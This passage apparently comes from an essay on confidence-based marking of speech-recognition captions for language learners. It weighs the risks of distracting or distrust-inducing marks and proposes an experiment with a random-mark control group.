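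Marks on individual words are especially likely to be tiresome when the captions are bad. In Pucci's English lecture with poor sound, 23% of the words had scores below 90%. The four-band format would have shown nearly a quarter of the text in red while the lecturer was talking and the students were trying to read the slides. With recordings like this, it would be better to warn students once that the captions are unreliable, or to turn the captions off.

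Needless distrust is harder to avoid, because half the words struck through in the four-band format were correct. If the recogniser gives low scores to rare words, learners may reject new vocabulary that the film could have taught them. In Qiu's subtitle experiment, viewers who suspected machine translation also felt less involved in the story, although the suspicion may not have been the cause.

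A warning such as "This word may be wrong. Listen again" could help because it gives the learner something to do, whereas a line through the word suggests discarding it. When a learner pauses the video, the software could also show the speech recogniser's second choice, such as "bats" beside "cats", so that the learner could replay the sentence and listen for one consonant. This would be little help during live captions, or to a beginner who can't hear the difference.

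An experiment could test whether marks based on confidence scores help learners. One group would watch a film with these marks, a second would see the same number of marks on randomly chosen words, and a third would see none. The second group is needed because any mark might make people pay more attention. Afterwards, the researchers would count how many false meanings each group had learned and how many correct words it had rejected. Confidence marks would be worth adding if the first group learned fewer false meanings than either of the other groups, without rejecting so many more correct words that the harm outweighed the benefit.
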